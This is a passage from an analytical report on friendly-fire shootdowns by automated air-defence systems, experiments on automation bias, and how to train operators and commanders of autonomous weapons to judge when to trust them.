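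Hawley's 2007 paper puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The Board's figure is better supported because its investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The two figures may measure different intervals, though. The difference matters because a crew can radio a neighbouring unit in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. The Board also thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

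Several things had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms.

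The American inquiry was more lenient toward the crew than the British one and said less about the weapon. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown and that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules as a contributory factor, along with Patriot's criteria, firing doctrine and training. The British finding seems more useful because transponders were known to fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

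### The Hornet, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until someone switched a launcher to ready.

Less than two weeks later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 Hornet back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after passing near Karbala. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command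 centre ordered two missiles launched, and White died.

Three mistaken reports are much weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause, as with repeated test passes over the same lorry. Two radars of the same type can easily make the same error.

Hawley gives a different account of the decision to fire, in which radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered the batteries to "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted position, where there was no missile, and homed in on the Hornet.

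Central Command described people who mistook an aircraft for a missile and chose to shoot, while Hawley describes a phantom missile and an order that nobody meant as an order to fire. Hawley's version explains more, because Central Command's summary did not say how operators confused a plane with a much faster missile. But Hawley published it 14 years later in a personal essay, and part of it is Hawley's own belief about what the crew knew. Because the full reports are classified, outsiders cannot determine which account is right.

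Responsibility is just as unclear. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report from the time, says investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, and considers the recommendation hindsight bias.

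### Two wrong targets in eleven engagements

Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war were against friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent, although with so few engagements the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in only about one sortie in 20,000.

Friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for each of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board thought that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq. It recommended more operator control.

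Tighter control also carries risks. After the Hornet was shot down, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. It was lucky, then, that Iraq fired no more of them. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against mass missile attacks, where operators trying to approve every shot could be overwhelmed.

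### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracks and controls its missiles, recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

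The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to fit new information to an expected story, in this case an air attack in support of the gunboats. The data were also imperfect, because one operator picked up a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft still at the airport. The display gave altitude as a number, so operators had to compare readings to see that the aircraft was climbing.

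*Machine Failing* (2024) uses Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. This later interpretation fits Patriot's broad criteria more easily than the Vincennes, where the most important data were correct, but it can still explain why the crew misread them so easily.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

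The Truman's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the investigation report. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours. Observers aboard the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two were still flying and appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship missile.

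The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly on the voyage. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. As in the Tornado case, the crew treated missing information as a sign of an enemy. A display that distinguished "no reply" from "IFF not working" might have made them hesitate.

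The captain decided to fire. After the first report of the engagement, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The order could not have helped the first jet, whose crew had only seconds, but by the time it came, the ship had targeted a third jet.

The investigators concluded that the faulty equipment did not excuse the decision, which they judged wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain and preventable at several levels. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little training with the carrier group, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning the cruiser's crew did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days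 with the group it was defending. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 but blacked out many of the report's conclusions, including those on discipline.

### Incidents of 2025 and 2026

Two later shootdowns are not yet evidence about automated engagement, because Central Command has not attributed either to it. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that a full investigation is still under way, and that the Pentagon now calls such cases "incorrect targeting" instead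 of "friendly fire".

### Separating the causes

The older cases have enough detail to separate findings from interpretations. In the table, "finding" means what an official inquiry established, and "interpretation" means what Hawley or other writers concluded later, or what seems to follow from the facts.

| | Technical fault | Untested condition | Training gap | Rules, time and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
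| Tornado | Aircraft's transponder failed (finding) | Broad missile criteria in airspace full of friendly aircraft (interpretation) | Little practice with false alarms (finding) | Loose self-defence rules, about a minute, missing codes and links (finding) |
| Hornet | False track from radar interference (interpretation) | Automatic mode with launchers on standby (interpretation) | Director did not foresee the launch (interpretation) | Mistaken reports reinforced one another (finding) |
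| Flight 655 | Aegis worked as designed (finding) | Flawed software development (interpretation) | Crew misread data under stress (finding) | Under four minutes, during a gun battle (finding) |
| Gettysburg | IFF and Link 16 faults (finding) | Software faults that surfaced in combat (interpretation) | Too little time with the carrier group (finding) | Incomplete air picture, ignored or unheard calls to cease fire (finding) |

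Everything in the "untested condition" column is interpretation, probably because investigators ask what went wrong in the incident and seldom what testers had covered years before. The clearest example is the Hornet case, where commanders had improvised the standby procedure within days during a war, and it is hard to see when anyone could have tested how crews would use it.

The Tornado case fits the column less well. If Hawley is right about the earlier operational tests, testers had already seen this general kind of error, and more testing would not have helped unless someone told the crews. Hawley also reports that a classified Army inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. The soldiers in these cases counted as trained because they had passed the course, but the course had not prepared them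 to question what the screen showed.

### What carries over to weapons that search for targets

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often crews misread automated weapons, because the loss of a jet leads to an inquiry but a crew that correctly holds its fire usually leaves no public record. Successful engagements also produce little public detail. When Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian missile attack on Al Udeid air base in June 2025, CENTCOM credited the crews' rapid and coordinated response in *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) but did not explain how they had worked with the software.

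Tests provide less selective evidence because testers also see the successes. Hawley found that conditions like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in a later test of software meant to correct them. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no counts, but the recurrence makes it hard to attribute the shootdowns to bad luck.

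People misidentify targets in war with or without automation, and the cases do not show that automation makes the error more common. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes how American gunners, working without computers, fired on 144 of their own transport planes and destroyed 23 during the invasion of Sicily in 1943. In Iraq, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy missile site. A fair comparison would need error rates with and without automation under similar conditions.

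Some of the causes should nonetheless apply to a drone that searches a road for troop carriers. Its target profile can be too broad, as Patriot's was, and the drone may encounter far more harmless objects than targets. Its crew can also misunderstand what it will do in a particular mode, as the tactical director did in Hawley's account.

Time pressure is less of a factor for a commander launching an autonomous drone than it was for the Patriot and Gettysburg crews, who thought a missile was coming at them or at forces they were protecting. A commander who sends a drone to search an area may have hours to check the map and the intelligence, and can often decide not to launch. But once the drone is out of contact, nobody has even the minute that the Patriot crew had to decide. The crews trusted an icon when they fired, whereas the commander has to trust the target profile and the test results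 before launch. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, are relevant to both kinds of trust. However, a better display at the moment of firing helps only if someone is still watching, and the Defense Science Board's remedy of more operator control works only for weapons that remain in contact.

Air forces also know where their own aircraft should be, give them transponders, and notice when one fails to return. Civilian lorries have no military transponders, and an army that destroys one by mistake may never find out. The public record probably contains too many failures relative to successes for air defence, but it could easily contain too few for weapons that search for targets on land.

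## How do people judge when to trust an automated system?

In an experiment, unlike in a shootdown inquiry, researchers can count both how often people judge a machine correctly and how often they misjudge it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1990s, at first mostly with students and pilots and more recently with military cadets.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on the machine's wrong advice. For example, an operator approves a strike because the screen labels a bus as a troop carrier, even though the camera shows passengers at the windows. An error of omission is missing something because the machine gave no alert. Refugees might walk into the search area without the software flagging them, and an operator waiting for an alert doesn't look.

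People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A crew that has seen several false alarms may dismiss a correct warning about a missile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the crew of the Vincennes as an example, but this is debatable because the crew seem to have misread the Aegis data rather than disbelieved it.

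Calibrated trust means relying on a system neither more nor less than its reliability in the situation at hand justifies. An operator may be right to rely on a recogniser in the desert by day but not in a snowy forest, so the right level of caution changes with the conditions.

### Why reliable systems dull attention

Checking a machine takes time, and if the machine is nearly always right, almost every check finds nothing. If an alert system makes one mistake in 1,000 readings, an operator who checks one reading a minute will work for about 17 hours, on average, before finding a mistake. During that time, the operator also has to attend to the radio and the map. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that people over-rely on automation largely because, when they have several tasks, they turn their attention to the ones the machine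 isn't handling. They found the problem in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate aid can still let fewer errors through. Suppose a crew catches 80 per cent of the errors of an aid that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of the errors of an aid that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Uncaught errors then make up 2 per cent of the first aid's outputs and 0.7 per cent of the second's. But the crew misses most of the second aid's errors, so planners who assume that an attentive human will catch the rare failures of a very reliable weapon are probably assuming too much.

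### Flight simulations with a fallible aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments of the late 1990s, describes 80 students using a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

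Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41 per cent, of the six events that it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18, or 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid improved their handling of ordinary events.

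These students estimated that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They failed to check it even though they believed it missed some events, so telling people that a machine makes mistakes may do little to make them look for those mistakes.

In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Adding a second person to monitor the system made no measurable difference to either kind of error, which is a poor sign for procedures that rely on a second person looking at the same screen. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction also made no measurable difference, and neither did telling students in training that they must check. Explaining the two kinds of error to students in advance led them to follow fewer wrong instructions (an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but it did not reduce the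 number of unannounced events they missed.

Skitka also tested whether people follow wrong advice because they never look at other evidence or because they look and discount it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They also read how reliable each source was, for example 50 per cent for the computer and 80 per cent for the gauges. Most chose the more reliable source, whether it was the computer or the gauges. This suggests that the errors in the simulator came mainly from not looking, and that people can use reliability figures sensibly if they have them when they decide and have time to read them.

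### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

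People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent probability of switching their answer after AI advice. The probability rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Some of the advice was right, so the share of switches that led to the right answer is more informative than the rate of switching. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

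In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, including trials where the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. The rates for trials with wrong advice only, estimated from the study's statistical model, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

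The cadets had studied more about AI, but they were also better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. A difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. AI background did not predict errors in this model, so the result does not support the curve in the earlier survey. But the model tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve. The cadets did better, but the study does not show which part of their education or selection was responsible.

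Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. They say they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 516 trials for the cadets. That is close to the number of easier rounds in which the cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 experimental conditions ≈ 524). If the 516 trials include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer was counted as rejecting good advice.

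Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging for anyone who wants test results to guide use, but in this experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random. People who respond this way will do well if the description is accurate, but badly if the software has changed since it was tested.

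### Simulated drone strikes

People relied on AI much more in an experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each trial, the 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a humanlike robot agree or disagree, then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but its answers were actually random.

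When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of their first one than those who kept theirs, and they were no more confident after the change.

The drone participants probably differed from the cadets in large part because they couldn't check their answers. Cadets could compare the wing in front of them with a guide, while the drone participants had only a fading memory and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable for someone who is only half sure, if there is some reason to think the adviser is better, but these participants had no such evidence. An operator who lacks test results for the weapon's current surroundings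 is in much the same position.

### Explanations, confidence, time pressure and accountability

Having a machine explain its advice can increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found this risk when explanations were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made people check the output independently worked better. If a display highlights a vehicle's square outline as the reason for calling it a troop carrier, the explanation may be true but not help the operator rule out a bakery van with the same outline.

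A system can also report when it has low confidence in its output. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) compared two image classifiers that were both 80 per cent accurate. Participants rated the one with better self-assessment about 34 per cent higher for trust. They also stepped in less often when it didn't need help and more often when it did, and the combined results of human and machine improved. Only eight people took part in each round, and the method, like a run-time monitor, is little help when the machine is wrong but reports high confidence.

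People's confidence in their own judgement is also a rough guide to when they should rely on automation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), participants compared faces with automated help. Their first answers were right 74 per cent of the time when they called them definite and 57 per cent when they called them guesses. They relied on the automation more under time pressure. Fatigue may distort confidence further. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) studied software that points out possible undersea threats. Participants' reliance on it was reasonably well calibrated and did not change as they tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert.

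The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, however, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for accuracy or overall performance. The pilots in the 1998 study also tended to "remember" expected evidence that had not been there, which is a reason for investigators to prefer recordings to a crew's recollection.

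Training people with examples of a system's failures is more promising than giving them a general warning. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants experienced an automated aid's rare failures during training, while others were only told that failures could happen. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the underlying data before accepting the aid's advice. However, the experiment had only 24 participants, and people who check more data can still miss an error in it.

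Operators can also make their own decision before they see the machine's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) found that performance in a face-matching task dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. It also cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if it comes as a second opinion. But Holbrook's participants decided first, and most still deferred to the machine. The method probably works only if people have good evidence of their own when they first decide.

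### Trust, reliance, accuracy and prediction

Researchers measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust a system, but the answer can combine several beliefs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on research that separates trust in a system's capability and reliability from trust that it is sincere and ethical. For example, a targeting system may reliably find enemy vehicles but take no account of the civilians beside them. Two officers could both call this system trustworthy, even if one means only that it hits its targets.

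Reliance is what people do, such as accepting advice or skipping a check. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), participants working with an AI that looked for troop movements could choose whether to open the satellite data behind each classification, so the researchers could directly observe when they checked. How much people rely on a system does not show whether they rely on it when they should. Suppose 80 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. One operator accepts exactly those 80, while another accepts 80 at random, on average 64 right and 16 wrong. Both rely on the system 80 per cent of the time, but only the first can tell good advice from bad. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for this ability to tell the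 difference and act on it.

The accuracy of the joint decision matters most for the outcome, and researchers need to compare it with people's accuracy alone. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), participants sorted the same images first without advice and then with it. But a good average can hide a serious weakness, as it did with Skitka's students. A crew can also score well just because the machine made few mistakes during the test.

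Testing how well people predict a system's errors is the only direct way to measure whether they understand its likely effects. An instructor could show an operator 40 scenes from earlier trials, ask the operator to predict whether the recogniser will classify the vehicles in each one correctly, and compare the predictions with the recorded results. A commander could do the same with planned search areas. The Pentagon's test manual already requires testers to evaluate how well users predict a system's actions. Most of the experiments described here measured something else. Skitka, for example, asked students to estimate the aid's overall reliability, but a person can know that a system fails 6 per cent of the time without knowing that most of the failures happen at dusk.

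### From students and cadets to soldiers under fire

Most participants in these experiments faced no consequences for mistakes, and some were paid by the task, which gave them a reason to hurry. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing their usual kind of work, and the studies that did find bias in similar participants had much weaker evidence of it. Trained soldiers who know their equipment may therefore be less biased than the students were.

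Combat could also make people worse at judging when to trust a system. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that some findings from civilian work with robots apply to war without much change, but others do not, because soldiers may be injured, cut off from their unit or suddenly without a leader. The experiments on time pressure and fatigue also suggest that combat could worsen performance, though making a hurried decision about two faces is much less stressful than facing an approaching missile. The West Point cadets, who of these participants most resembled the intended users, did the task as a survey for a little course credit.

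Machine error rates also differ. The advice in the aircraft survey was wrong about half the time, and Skitka's aid made a mistake in 12 of 100 events. Operators of a fielded system that is wrong once in several thousand uses have much less reason to stay alert. They may miss a larger share of its errors than the students did, even if they are more skilled and motivated.

The percentages therefore do not transfer to a particular crew, but the experiments do show that pilots as well as students over-rely on automation, and that warnings reduce errors of commission more readily than errors of omission. Like the students who read about the burning engine, a commander planning a drone launch at a headquarters has time to compare sources and can use reliability figures, as long as they come from conditions like those the drone will meet. A sailor supervising an automatic gun late in a night watch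 is more like the students at the joystick. Before relying on that sailor to stop a wrong engagement, a navy would need to test how often tired crews notice one.

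## What must training teach operators and commanders?

A navy can test tired crews during training to find out how often they notice a wrong engagement. American policy partly requires this. The Department of Defense tells the military services to certify operators' training in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. Certified operators should be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The services must also set up, and periodically review, training that helps both operators and commanders understand the weapon. But the certification clause covers only operators, so nobody has to certify that the commander who chooses where and when to use the weapon has understood the test results.

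Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that its training, doctrine and controls have been demonstrated to support human judgement. They must also verify that operators and commanders use the training. This check does not cover weapons exempt from senior review, such as supervised guns that defend a crewed ship, but the services must still train those crews. The directive sets no course length, pass mark or expiry date for an operator's certificate.

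In June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite that could change these clauses. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or restricted the judgement of commanders and operators. Less testing would also weaken training, because instructors can teach a weapon's limits only after someone has found them.

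### A syllabus with exercises

Many course subjects follow from the directive's wording and from mistakes crews have made, although the directive does not list them. A course for users of a drone that searches for troop carriers might look like this.

Training must teach operators and commanders the conditions in which a weapon was tested. An instructor can hand out the test summary and ten mission orders, then ask trainees to decide which missions the tests covered and identify how the others differ. One order might match the tests in terrain, light and target but specify a newer software version, a difference that is easy to overlook.

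In one exercise, trainees use error rates to estimate how many civilian vehicles a weapon will wrongly flag in a given setting. The test summary gives an error rate of 0.5 per cent for desert, with an upper bound of about 1.3 per cent. If 400 civilian vehicles will pass through the search area, trainees should expect about two wrong flags, or perhaps five if the true rate is at the upper bound. The instructor then announces that it is market day and 1,000 vehicles will pass. The estimates rise to five and 13, and the trainees have to decide whether they would still launch. If the market is in a town, they should also object that the desert figures no longer apply.

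**Signs of failure.** Trainees watch recordings of flights with faults that the software did not flag. In one, the recogniser fails to detect people walking into the search area. In another, the drone's reported position has frozen. The instructor measures how long each trainee takes to notice the fault. In Skitka's experiments, warning people about this kind of error did little to reduce it, so trainees probably need to experience such failures.

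Operators and commanders can learn how jamming and decoys affect target selection through an exercise on a closed range. One group uses a jammer, paint and tarpaulins to try to make an unarmed drone select buses or ignore troop carriers. The other group predicts which tricks will work, and then the groups swap roles. The instructor should keep adding tricks that nobody has mentioned. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites the Defense Science Board's advice to give Patriot crews scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". It warns that replaying the surprises of 2003 would not be enough, because the next war will bring different ones.

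Training must teach operators to set limits on the area and duration of a search. For example, refugees in vehicles might be 8 kilometres from the search area and moving towards it at 20 kilometres an hour, so they would arrive in 24 minutes. If a trainee sets a 20-minute search, the drone will still be searching when the refugees arrive, because it needs ten minutes to reach the area and its timer starts only when it gets there. The trainee has to shorten the search to well under 14 minutes, move the area or wait.

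Training must teach operators that they cannot count on correcting a bad launch decision later. In a simulator, a drone dives for 12 seconds and cannot pull out during the last four. A family appears on the camera at varying moments, which gives the trainee at most eight seconds to notice them, decide and send the abort command. In some runs, the trainee cannot stop the attack because the family appears too late or the radio link is down.

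Crews also need to know what each command does in each mode. The tactical director in Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown may not have known this. Just Security notes that some weapons are kept semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. Their crews should learn how the weapon behaves in the forbidden autonomous mode and how to recognise that someone has switched that mode on.

### Operators, commanders, planners and legal advisers

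An article in Just Security describes human control as a series of judgements spread over a system's life cycle, not a single act by one person. Different people make these judgements, so each needs training suited to their job. All of them should know the conditions the weapon was tested in and the main ways it fails. Instructors can test each group with scenarios it has not seen before.

| Role | What the person most needs to know | A possible test |
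|---|---|---|
| Operator | Modes, display, signs of failure, how late an attack can be stopped | Predict the recogniser's errors in recorded scenes, then stop a wrong attack in a simulator |
| Commander | Error rates by setting, likely traffic, value of the target | Approve, change or refuse a set of missions and forecast the wrong flags in each |
| Planner | Flight times, boundaries, movements of civilians and friendly units | Set an area and a timer, then compare them with recorded traffic |
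| Legal adviser | What triggers a strike, how errors affect expected civilian harm | Find the missing facts in a mission order and say which would change the advice |

Commanders have to learn not to rely on autonomous weapons to interpret their intent as people do. Hepworth and colleagues describe how Australian doctrine relies on the commander's intent, a concise statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. A lieutenant who knows that the purpose is to open a road for supply lorries will probably avoid destroying its only bridge. A drone has only its target profile and its limits, so somebody has to turn the intent into settings. An instructor could give the same statement of intent to a planner and an operator in separate rooms and compare the areas, times and targets they choose. Large differences would show that the commander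 had not been clear enough.

Legal advisers need to know what the weapon detects, though they do not need to operate the console. An adviser who thinks that the drone recognises "enemy vehicles", when it actually matches outlines and heat, will not ask about civilian lorries with the same outline. An international political declaration on military AI expects commanders to exercise "appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, suggests that this means making conscious decisions for the particular context, informed by the system's function, training on it, knowledge of the target and surroundings, and the law of war. A legal adviser can check whether a commander has each kind of information before approving a mission.

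Instructors can score trainees' predictions using the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. Trainees state the probability that the recogniser will make an error in each of a set of unseen scenes. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with an error counted as 1 and a correct result as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose the recogniser makes an error in four of 40 scenes. A trainee who knows only the overall error rate and answers 10 per cent every time scores 0.09. One who gives 70 per cent to six scenes, including all four errors, and 2 per cent to the rest scores about 0.03. The difference reflects knowledge of when the recogniser fails. With only four errors, though, a lucky guess can change the score considerably, so instructors would need several sets of scenes before failing anyone.

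### Drill, long practice or handling

Drill means repeating a fixed sequence until a crew can perform it when tired or frightened. It is cheap, and an instructor can immediately see when someone skips a step. It suits tasks with one correct order, such as loading a search boundary or sending the abort command. Hawley and colleagues accept that step-by-step standards might suit moving and setting up a Patriot battery, but they object to using them for the air battle, in which crews decide what to do from ambiguous cues and several courses of action can lead to the same result. In their view, a trainee could pass every individual task and still be "clueless" about the whole job. Hawley later called crews trained this way "brittle", meaning that, like Patriot's algorithms, they cope badly with unusual situations.

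After Patriot, Hawley and colleagues urged much deeper expertise. Their method starts by analyzing the job as crews do it now, because an old task list may be out of date. Instructors break the job into skills, write several scenarios for each skill and gradually combine them. After every run, a coach explains why the trainees' decisions were good or bad. Hawley and colleagues argue that without this feedback, running scenarios is just "free play" and teaches little. Trainees finish when they meet a standard for the whole job, however long that takes. By then they should have a mental model of how the system works that lets them predict the effects of their own actions.

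The US Navy came to similar conclusions after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. More than ten years of research convinced it that Aegis crews needed to practise adapting to ambiguous situations and to practise as teams.

Training operators and commanders mainly takes time. Hawley and colleagues cite one estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity, and another of 10,000 hours. At ten hours a week, 5,000 hours takes almost ten years. The estimates depend on what counts as an expert, and a drone operator may need fewer hours than a Patriot crew. Even so, soldiers who change jobs every few years are unlikely to become experts, and coaches and good scenarios are expensive. Simulators make practice cheaper, but Hawley warns that the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are also the hardest to train for.

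Even expert training may not be enough, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts also over-rely on automation. By 2017 Hawley had become less optimistic, and wrote that reliably supervising a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". That objection applies more to a sailor watching an automatic gun at night than to a commander planning a launch.

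In 2026 Wood proposed that soldiers should work with AI systems as handlers work with combat dogs. These soldiers would join while developers are still training the software. They would learn what data it is trained on, see its mistakes and how engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it. On operations, they would refuse to use the system if they judged the danger to civilians too great. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have some say over retraining. Wood argues that familiarity matters more than seeing inside the software, because dog owners can often sense that something is wrong without being able to explain it, but that good predictions still require some technical knowledge.

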